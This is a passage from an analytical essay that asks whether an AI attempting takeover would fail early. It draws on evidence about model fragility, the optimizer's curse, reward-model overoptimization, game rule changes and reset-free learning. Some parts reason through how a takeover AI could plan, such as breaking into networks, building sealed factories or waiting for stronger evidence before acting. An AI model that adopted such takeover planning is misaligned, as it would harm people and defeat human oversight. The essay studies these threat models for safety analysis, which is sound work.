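| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Some of these models had learned much less than their original scores suggest. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to keep doing the original task. OpenVLA-OFT scored about the same on one group of tasks when it was given no instruction. Performance also dropped when the researchers moved the target object, which suggests that the models had memorised its usual position. These regularities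 held throughout training, so a model could rely on them without penalty until they changed.

The newer model, ABot-M0, did better, especially in the columns where π0 nearly always failed. It succeeded on 80 per cent of all 10,030 altered tasks without extra training. The comparison is loose because the models differ in many ways. Even ABot-M0 lost about a third of its success rate when the camera or the starting pose changed. Still, the failure rate depends so much on the choice of model that it is a poor basis for predicting how a much more capable AI would do.

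The size and kind of change also matter. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the robot model GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent as the camera shift grew through three levels of severity. Rewording the instruction made no difference at any level, and success rose from 72 to 81.5 per cent as the distracting objects became more severe. A moderate change in something the model relies on can therefore do more harm than a large change in something it ignores.

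Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attacked a related kind of robot model by making small changes to its camera images that left them visually close to the originals. Success fell from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. Moving the camera, with no attacker involved, did more damage than that to π0 and UniVLA. The figures can't show which danger is greater, because the models differ and the attackers limited themselves to small changes. They do show that a broad change can be as damaging as a targeted one.

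Models that only interpret images have similar problems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that altering images to cause errors lowered the model LLaVA's accuracy in answering questions about them by up to 36 percentage points, while the drop for Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at around 10. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta with ordinary edits such as compression and changes of brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which also made programs that relied on the models less accurate.

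The fragility inference can therefore hold without an opponent if a takeover changes something that stayed constant throughout the AI's training and that its skills depend on. The robot models had trained on a narrow set of scenes, in which much stayed constant. An AI trained on a large part of human writing would have encountered much more variation, so fewer changes would be unlike anything in its training.

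### The agent's own search

An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value is also searching, and its search favours plans whose value it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs even when no individual estimate is biased.

Suppose there are n plans with true values t₁, …, tₙ, and the agent has estimates V₁, …, Vₙ that are each correct on average. It picks the plan with the highest estimate. Call the chosen plan c and the truly best plan b. Then V(c) is at least V(b), because the agent picked c, and t(c) is at most t(b), because b is the best. It follows that

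V(c) − t(c) ≥ V(b) − t(b)

The right side averages zero because the estimate for b is correct on average. The left side therefore averages zero or more, so the chosen plan is on average worth no more than predicted, and usually less.

The overestimate is largest when the plans are all equally good, because the agent's choice then depends only on the errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate varies with the number of plans as follows.

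| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The figures for 3 and 10 plans come from Smith and Winkler. Those for larger numbers of plans follow from a formula for the average of the highest of n estimates, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives. Searching more plans makes the agent more overconfident, but each extra plan adds less than the one before.

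The effect shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure, which they traced to an error in their simulation. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If every plan relies on the same forecast of how much computing power will be available, a mistake in that forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't change which plan looks best.

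An agent can overestimate a plan and still be right to choose it. If ten plans are each worth 0, an agent that expects 1.54 from its choice will get less than it expected, but no other plan would have done better. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, says that correcting for the curse usually doesn't change which plan ranks highest. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others.

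### Plans that exploit a learned model

Unequal noise is likely when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, because such models tend to be accurate near their training data and unreliable far from it.

Suppose an agent uses a model to estimate the value of 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. 990 of the plans are familiar and worth 0, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar and worth −2, and the errors about them have a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate for a familiar plan will be about 0.3, while the highest for an unfamiliar plan will average −2 + 3 × 1.54, or about 2.6. The agent will pick an unfamiliar plan about 92 per cent of the time, even though only 1 per cent of the plans are unfamiliar and all of those are worse than the familiar ones.

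A planner can exploit its own model in this way, just as an attacker exploits a victim. A robot's planner might find a movement that a learned simulator wrongly predicts will produce a burst of speed, and choose it over every movement that would work. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such an error.

Uesato and colleagues faced this problem in their own search for falls. They repeatedly drew a limited number of random poses and tested the one for which their network predicted the highest chance of falling. They did not search all possible poses for the highest prediction because, they point out, nothing guarantees that the true chance is also high there. Random sampling kept the search among the kind of poses the network had learned about.

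When a self-play program overrates a move, it soon corrects the error by playing the move and learning from the result. But an AI that plans something for the first time in a changed world gets no such correction until after it has acted.

### Optimising against a reward model

The most careful measurements of a learned model failing under optimisation concern *reward models*. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons which of two answers they would prefer. Developers use its scores in place of human judgement to train language models, but it inevitably makes mistakes.

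Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large, fixed "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Finally, they checked the results with the gold model.

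Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the true score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the best-of-n formula gives a true score of 0.90 for n = 10, 1.25 for n = 1,000 and 1.16 for n = 60,000. The true score rises and then falls, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

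The simplest form of the optimizer's curse can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Then a proxy score of 4 corresponds to an average true score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 to an average true score of 3. The gap between the two widens, but the true score still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't meet these assumptions or another kind of failure is involved. One possible explanation is that errors grow as answers move away from the training data, as in the example with unfamiliar plans.

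Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so over that range, at least, a larger, more capable model did not exploit the proxy more.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varies the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on √(log M) fits well across proxy sizes, optimisation methods and levels of noise in the comparisons. Five hundred times as many comparisons increase √(log M) by only 40 per cent, so the amount of data needed to keep improving a reward model grows quickly.

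### Disappointment and defeat

So an agent's own search can lead it to its flaws even without an opponent, which restores part of the inference that the agent is fragile. But the agent looks for plans with a high predicted value, many of which are merely mediocre when the prediction is too high, whereas an attacker looks for situations in which the agent fails completely.

The two cases also differ in what happens after a mistake. When the agent expects 3.2 from a plan and gets 0, it can lower its estimate for that plan and others like it, then try something else. But once the attacker had found a position that KataGo misjudged, it steered towards that position in game after game and played on until it had captured the ring.

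An agent can only correct a failure that it notices, and a change in its inputs can make failures both rarer and harder to notice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested vision models with patches designed to fool them. On familiar images, one model, InternVL3-2B, had a failure rate of 57.7 per cent. Almost all of these failures were omissions (56.7 per cent), which a later stage of the system can detect. On unfamiliar street scenes from the driving company Waymo, its failure rate was lower, at 35.4 per cent, but its omission rate was only 4.6 per cent. In nearly nine out of ten failures on these scenes, the model reported the object in the wrong place or as something else, which later stages cannot detect. Conventional object detectors showed far less of this change.

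Li and colleagues identify a similar problem in robot models that predict the results of their actions. An attack could change a robot's actions while leaving its predicted future close to normal, so checking only the prediction might miss the failure. KataGo's estimated chance of winning also stayed close to 100% until just before it lost the ring.

If the error is in how the agent scores results, the agent won't detect the failure. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the true score had begun to fall, so an agent that judged its success by the proxy would measure only improvement. Such an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The reward-model experiments are therefore much more a warning about misdirected AI than evidence for early failure, which would require errors in the agent's predictions of what its actions will do.

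The optimizer's curse supports one part of the early-failure argument, the claim that failed takeover attempts will come before successful ones. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 takeover plans that are all worth 0. Its estimates of their value have independent errors of standard deviation 1, and it acts as soon as any estimate exceeds 3. There is a 74 per cent chance that at least one estimate will. An AI that ignored the curse could easily act too soon. But *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an explanation of the curse from a standard AI textbook, so a capable AI would probably know about it and could demand stronger evidence before acting.

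### Remedies and their limits

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such plans usually are. If the true values are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error in an estimate V has variance s², the best adjusted estimate is

V / (1 + s²)

Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and plan B has an estimated value of 2.5 with an error variance of 4. The adjusted estimates are 1.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent should choose A. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by adjusted estimates removes the optimizer's curse, as long as the probabilities behind the adjustment are right. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. This is especially hard to answer for a transformed world, because there is no record of how similar plans turned out.

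A cruder method is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 plans, a penalty of two standard deviations lowers the best familiar estimate from 0.3 to 0.1 and the best unfamiliar one from 2.6 to −3.4, so the agent rightly chooses the familiar plan. But the agent has to know that its errors about unfamiliar plans are large. If it believed that their standard deviation was 0.3 instead of 3, the penalty would lower the unfamiliar estimate only to 2.0, and the agent would still choose that plan. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that models were often overconfident, and that making their confidence reliable was harder on data unlike the training data. Some systems built to detect unusual images could not reliably flag random noise.

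*Conservative planning* limits how far the agent's choices can move from familiar behaviour. In the reward-model experiments, Gao and colleagues added a penalty on divergence from the original model. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the optimisation early and did not improve the score at any given distance from the original model, although they caution that this could depend on their settings. For a takeover, conservative planning also has the drawback of ruling out the most radical plans, but the slower change would make early failure less likely.

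Testing the chosen plan again can remove the bias. The plan was chosen because its first estimate was the highest of many, but a new, independent estimate plays no part in that choice, so it will be correct on average. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the best-looking options most closely for this reason. An agent could also attack its own plans in simulation, as Uesato and colleagues did with their robots, and fix the flaws before acting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that preparing systems for worst cases may also help with unusual events.

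Tests for an AI's weaknesses have to be good enough to find them. Carlini describes a published defence that seemed to protect an image classifier from attack. When he changed one character in the attack code, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 5 per cent. A plan can also pass a test in simulation only because of errors in the simulator.

Random testing in the real world avoids that problem but needs a great many trials. Uesato and colleagues calculate that to show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a company must drive it at least that far. Statistical forecasts can reduce the number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how quickly the highest risks grow within a sample of 1,000 queries and extrapolates to the highest risks among 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 per cent of 7,725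 queries to forecast the worst risks in the rest. Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so neither could predict how often an AI would fail in a world that its own actions had greatly changed.

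## Fixed rules against an environment whose rules can change

The positions that an attacker forced on KataGo were strange but legal, so the program could still list every move and work out exactly what each would do to the board. An AI that reshaped the world could lose this certainty, because its own actions might change which kinds of action are possible and what they lead to.

### What a board game holds constant

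Researchers usually describe a learning agent's environment by its states, the available actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward. In Go, these stay the same in every game, as do the number of players and what each can see. In the real world, an AI's actions could change any of these.

| Held constant | In Go | How an AI's actions could change it in the world |
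|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Place a stone or pass | It designs a new kind of drone, and its rivals copy the design |
| Transition rules | A group with no liberties comes off the board | Its trading profits alarm a legislature, which requires a human signature on large transfers, so orders that used to go through now fail |
| Players | Two, from the first move to the last | Its break-ins lead several governments to set up a joint defence agency |
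| Observation | Both players see the whole board | Companies notice that it profits from their published figures and stop publishing them |
| Victory condition | Control more of the board | It hoards a currency, and the state replaces that currency |

A change of rules does not always hurt an agent. In CartPole, a simple control task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) reports that reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of the push made no difference to an optimal agent that could not adapt. A constant sideways force did make a difference, because it changes which way the agent should push. The paper measures the harm by *regret*, which here means the performance an agent loses by keeping the policy that was best under the old rules, so the agent can ignore a change that causes zero regret.

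Much of an AI's world could therefore change without disrupting its plans. But a takeover changes who can do what, so it is likely to change the best action in at least some later situations.

### What the search takes from the rules

At each position on its imagined board, AlphaZero's search computes, for every action a,

Q(a) + C × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

and follows the action with the highest total. Q(a) is the average value the search has found after a so far, and π(a) is the probability that the network gives to a. N is the number of visits to the position, and n(a) is the number of those visits that continued with a. The constant C sets how strongly the search favours actions that it has rarely tried.

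This helps only if imagined moves have the same results as real ones. Suppose a simulator gets each step right with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent and never cancel. It will predict a line of 10 moves correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and a line of 50 about 60 per cent of the time. A simulator that uses the exact rules of Go will predict the results of either line correctly every time.

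DeepMind's later program MuZero plans with a learned model instead of a supplied simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third gives move probabilities and a value estimate for any internal state. MuZero searches through these predicted states, and it matched AlphaZero's strength in board games without using their rules to look ahead.

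MuZero can plan without being given the rules, but the rules still have to stay the same while it learns them. Its list of possible actions, the format of its observations and the source of its reward also stay fixed. If a rule changed after training, AlphaZero could be given a corrected simulator and plan with the right rules, though its judgement of moves and positions would still be outdated. Both MuZero's judgement and its learned rules would be outdated until it had trained on games played under the new rules.

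### AlphaZero in an altered maze

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) directly tests agents that have the right rules but outdated judgement. Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two walls lay across the route, each with an opening at its left or right end. After training, the researchers moved the openings. The search used a correct map of the new maze, but the network had been trained only on the old one.

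Standard AlphaZero did worst when both openings had switched sides, which made the old best route useless. Its score barely improved even with a relatively large search budget.

Even when a search has the right map, the network guiding it can keep it from exploring an open route. Suppose the network gives the old, blocked route a value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.99, and the open route a value of 0.3 and a probability of 0.01. The search has tried the open route once, and C is 0.5, as it was in training. If the values did not change, the bonus for the open route would outweigh the 0.3 gap in value only after about 15,000 simulations. The agents used 64 simulations per move in training.

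The search does lower the value of the blocked route, but slowly. Bumping into a wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so the value falls only because each step of delay multiplies future reward by 0.95. In the example, the blocked route's value falls below 0.3 only on an imagined path that bumps into the wall 14 times in a row.

Tamassia and Böhmer restored near-optimal play with three changes to the search and none to the network:

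- They set C to 0, so that the search always followed the highest value and looked further ahead along fewer paths.
- They kept the relevant part of the search tree after each real step, where standard AlphaZero starts again from nothing.
- They deleted any imagined action that returned the agent to a square it had already visited on the same path.

The last change mattered most. Without it, performance stayed close to zero at every budget tested, because the search kept hitting the same wall. Removing either of the other two changes hurt performance less, and the effect shrank as the search budget grew. Exploring less helped because wide exploration spread a small budget over many shallow paths. This is surprising, since an agent in a changed maze would seem to need more exploration.

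This is good evidence that a planner can overcome outdated instincts if it knows the new rules, but weak evidence about an agent that has to discover them. The maze also changed only once, before the test began, and the result of every action was certain. Tamassia and Böhmer expect that keeping the old search tree could do harm in an environment that keeps changing. People, rather than the planner, found and repaired the fault in the search.

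### Easier versions of familiar games

A program may do badly after a change because the new task is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) ruled out this explanation by making Atari video games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops whenever the ball is moving towards the program.

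In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so a program can judge the ball's height by looking at the paddle. Programs that had learned this shortcut missed the ball in the changed version, where the opponent's paddle stood still.

About 130 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the best of the standard learning programs, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the others lost more. Over a larger set of altered games, IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert humans. Programs that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels performed well when colours changed, but they did much worse after most changes to gameplay.

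The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most programs did badly on them, and the people could learn during their 15 minutes while the programs could not. The results still show that a program can reach superhuman scores by relying on a regularity unrelated to the purpose of the game.

A program that can learn again after a game changes may still adapt slowly. *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (2018) describes a program that had mastered Pong before facing an opponent with a paddle half the usual size. The program lost by 21 points, the worst possible score, and needed 5 million steps to adapt, as many as it had taken to learn the original game. A separate network that predicted how the game would unfold adjusted within 3,000 samples.

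The later paper *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its test, lava that had been harmless during training became dangerous. Dreamer and WorldCloner, two agents that learn a model of their environment, adapted fully. PPO, a standard method that directly learns what to do in each situation, was slower and never regained full performance. A model of the environment seems easier to revise than learned behavior, probably because one changed rule can make many learned actions wrong at once.

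### DARPA's tests of novelty

The American defence research agency DARPA studied this problem in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). It defined a novelty as anything that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's levels of novelty as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Some teams built the agents while others invented the changes and kept them secret.

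*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a method, dating from about 2020, for testing how agents respond to rule changes. An agent plays a long series of games, and at some point the evaluators change the rules for the rest of the series. The agent has to respond while it plays, since its developers cannot take it away to retrain. One of the test games was Monopoly, in which four players buy properties and charge each other rent.

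Small rule changes can require a new strategy. In Monopoly, a player may build on a property only after buying every property of its colour. If the evaluators give Boardwalk, the most expensive property, a colour of its own, its owner can build there at once. If they add a third die, the lowest possible roll is three, so a player on Park Place can't reach Boardwalk, two squares ahead, in one roll, and owning both becomes less profitable.

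Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, built the agent that did best on most measures in one round of the programme. They decided against training a large network as AlphaGo's developers had done, because they did not know what changes to prepare for. Their agent looks one action ahead and rates the resulting state s by a formula:

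V(s) = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly prospects

The formula adds the rent the agent expects to collect and subtracts the rent it expects to pay. The agent computes these and the other two terms from its current beliefs about prices, rents and dice probabilities. It estimates the dice probabilities from the rolls it sees. When it detects a change in a price, rent or probability, it puts the new number into the formula.

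An independent team tested the agent against three simple opponents. *Class* changes add new kinds of object or action, *attribute* changes alter numbers such as rents, and *representation* changes rearrange the board or the colours. The results, in per cent, were:

| Change | Difficulty | Agent's win rate | Best rival's win rate | Agent detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 | 64 | – |
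| Class | Easy | 71 | 58 | 40 |
| Class | Medium | 65 | 62 | 47 |
| Class | Hard | 29 | 43 | 48 |
| Attribute | Easy | 70 | 62 | 90 |
| Attribute | Medium | 94 | 69 | 90 |
| Attribute | Hard | 62 | 46 | 75 |
| Representation | Easy | 75 | 58 | 52 |
| Representation | Medium | 78 | 51 | 32 |
| Representation | Hard | 82 | 68 | 32 |

Most changes hurt the agent's performance only slightly, and a few improved it. The exception was the hard class changes, under which it won 29 per cent of games, close to the 25 per cent that four equal players would average. Its formula can account for a new rent but not for an unforeseen kind of object, which may explain the drop, although the evaluators did not reveal what the changes were. The best rival won 43 per cent there despite being weaker at ordinary Monopoly, so skill at the ordinary game did not predict how well an agent handled these changes.

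Agents that do learn by trial and error can recover from larger changes if they get enough practice. *NovelGym* (2024) tests agents on a crafting task in a small grid world, where they gather materials to build a pogo stick. Before the environment changed, every agent succeeded every time. One kind had learned the task by reinforcement learning and kept training after the change. A hybrid kind planned from a written list of each action's requirements and effects, and began to learn only when an action failed.

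| Change | Learner: success just after | Learner: steps to recover | Hybrid: success just after | Hybrid: steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an axe can fell trees | 0% | 114,000 | 31% | 68,000 |
| The agent must trade from one square further away | 6% | 351,000 | 50% | 96,000 |
| Fences surround the trees | 0% | 702,000 | 59% | 66,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 0% | 127,000 | 0% | 252,000 |

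Both kinds ended with success rates between 92 and 100 per cent. The learner needed between 3 and 18 per cent of the 4 million steps that its original training had taken, so it kept a good deal of what it knew. An attempt at the task lasts at most 400 steps, however, which means that even the quickest recovery in the table took at least 165 attempts. (What such practice would cost outside a simulator is a separate matter.)

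A fifth, helpful change added a chest containing everything needed for the pogo stick. The hybrid agent ignored the chest because it reconsidered its plan only after failures, and its old plan still worked. An AI built this way might keep working after a rule change but miss the opportunities the change created.

### Systems that work out the rules

These experiments used small, specialised programs, most of which had played only one version of their game. General-purpose models now do much better at working out unstated rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.50 per cent for the best frontier model in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April). In *OpenAI's GPT-6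 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's new model.

On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it remembers. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory management features. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test. The Next Web objected in a September 2026 headline that the impressive number "came from a harness, not the model".

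The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, and it is the right figure for measuring progress since March. The higher figure also matters for judging what an AI could do in a changed world, because an AI attempting anything ambitious would use the best software available to it.

Either score is strong evidence that AI systems do not always fail when the rules are new. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of closed games. Each has a designed solution and a small set of controls, and its hidden rules do not change when a player discovers them. A legislature, by contrast, can change a law when it notices an AI exploiting it.

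Training on games may also build skills useful elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games. After training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 8.6 per cent higher on mathematics tests. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert game records helped less.

However, gains in Qwen models need confirmation in other model families. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that an earlier Qwen model gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Such gains often failed to appear in other families. Mathematics also has fixed rules, so even a solid gain there would show that game training can improve reasoning, but not whether it helps when the rules change.

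### What skill at games says about power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that success at games is a poor guide to how AI will fare in the world. They accept that AlphaZero can learn chess from little more than a description of the game and enough computing power, but not that this is the trend in important real-world applications, which developers cannot easily simulate and where errors have serious consequences. Their example is self-driving cars, which develop through a loop much like self-play, in which better driving allows more realistic trips, and these supply better data for improving the driving. The loop took more than two decades instead of a few hours, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

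They add that gaining new knowledge about societies will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not let AI developers scale up these experiments rapidly. They also think chess is unusual in how far performance can exceed human ability. In forecasting elections, for example, they expect trained people to be close to the best accuracy that chance allows.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and answers these passages. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make arguments from present limits irrelevant. On driving, it replies that teenagers learn in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years. The group attributes the difference to *data efficiency*, how much a learner gets out of each experience,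 and sees no reason why AI should stay below the human level or stop there. It adds that the best forecasting performance has improved repeatedly, from pundits to selected "superforecasters" to teams of superforecasters with statistical tools.

The reply is convincing as an argument against a fixed limit on learning speed, but less so as evidence about changing rules, because a teenager learns on roads that others have already made orderly, after sixteen years of watching how people and objects behave. A model trained on much of what people have written may have a comparable head start. The driving example also leaves out how fast the rules change. An AI that needs three months to learn a new set of rules would be out of date for a quarter of the time if the rules changed once a year, and all the time if they changed every month.

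Another objection, from informal online debate about AI risk, is that large social systems are chaotic, so small errors in what a planner knows grow until even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. If a forecast's error doubled every week, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Proponents conclude that a superhuman planner would have little advantage over people in strategies that run for years, especially if those people had AI tools for short-term tasks such as engineering.

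One reply is that some things in the world remain predictable. Economic growth and technological progress have followed trends over long periods, so an agent can plan to gather resources and develop technology without predicting particular events. The proponents answer that fairly simple methods capture most of this predictability, and people can use those methods too. Another reply is that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make short-term plans. For instance, it could break into computer networks this week and decide later what to do with them.

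Chaos does weaken the robustness inference. A Go program can rely on its rules at any depth of search, but an AI would have no comparable rules for predicting how a remade society will behave. Chaos lends less support to the fragility inference, because the people resisting the AI would face the same uncertainty, and an AI that is no better than they are at ten-year strategy has not broken down.

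### Changes that make the world easier

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the change, often to cause trouble. An AI that reshaped the world would choose many of the changes itself, and it could favor those that made its surroundings simpler. The simulated news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues studied tended toward such changes.

People simplify environments for machines. Engineers keep pedestrians off motorways, and warehouse operators mark floors so that simple robots can find their way. An AI could similarly move production into closed sites, standardise the parts and replace human workers with machines it controls. A plan that depends on all five of a group of outsiders, each 80 per cent reliable, works about a third of the time. If the AI replaced them with systems it could predict 99 per cent of the time, the plan would work 95 per cent of the time, provided their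 errors were independent. But copies of a single AI might all make the same mistake, and the plan could then fail at every step at once.

This undercuts premise F3 of the fragility inference, that reshaping the world takes an AI further from its training than any odd position in a game does. A radically changed world could be closer than today's world to the conditions an AI handles well. For example, a sealed factory that runs on fixed procedures is more like a board game than a city is.

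But the AI would have to build that factory in the world as it is. It would need land, power, permits and suppliers, and people could change the rules once they saw what it was doing. Its knowledge would be least reliable during this period, after the old rules had begun to change but before it controlled the new ones.

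## Practice with free restarts against actions that cannot be undone

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can learn by trial and error as long as it survives its errors. Game programs always do, because after a loss they return to the starting position and play again with almost no penalty. They have done this far more often than any person could.

### How much practice the programs had

AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself in three days, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. DeepMind (2017) reported that it was even stronger after 40 days. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours, according to Silver and colleagues. The Go total is about 170 games per second. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish fewer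 than 200,000.

Developers often measure practice at video games in years of play. According to the technology site bit-tech, DeepMind said that each AlphaStar agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II in an early 14-day league. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, said in an online discussion that 200 years was the most any agent in the league had, equal to about 10 million ten-minute games.

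Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days on about 2 million frames every 2 seconds. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, so the program trained at about 33,000 times normal speed, for a total of some 16,000 years of play. The total would be four times as high if "frames" counts only those on which the program acts, which is every fourth frame.

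The developers could also start over. The 180 days of training took ten months because they sometimes restarted it or went back to an earlier version. They moved the trained program to a changed game or network more than twenty times, and many other attempts failed. They lost time with each failure, but they still had the old version.

### What a reset supplies

In standard reinforcement learning, each attempt begins in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. In Go, that state is always the empty board. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually take these restarts for granted, even though a learner may need millions of attempts and, outside a simulator, somebody has to set up each one.

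Independent attempts make it easy to tell which of two strategies is better. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network when a new one won 55 per cent of their games. Over 400 games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 55 per cent is two standard errors above even. AlphaZero produced 400 games of Go in less than three seconds. Nobody can independently rerun an election or a war 400 times to find out which strategy wins slightly more often.

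Resets also make it clearer which actions caused a result. A loss at Go can only be due to moves in that game, but a company may go bankrupt because of a decision made years before. Sharma and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained a simulated cheetah to run. Its performance fell drastically as they lengthened the time between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. The algorithm estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next, and they blamed the extreme length of the resulting chain of estimates. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps, without resetting the cheetah, effectively fixed the problem. The same fix failed for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish also had to get away from the target before it could practise again.

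Finally, a program with resets can safely explore moves that probably lose. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) observe that it is often easier to get into a bad state than out of it. A reset gets the agent out automatically. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a two-jointed robot arm to reach targets, with and without moving it back to its starting pose every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often stood still or stayed stuck at the limit of a joint. In other tasks, including one with a real robot, adding randomness to the agent's actions whenever progress stalled was an effective remedy.

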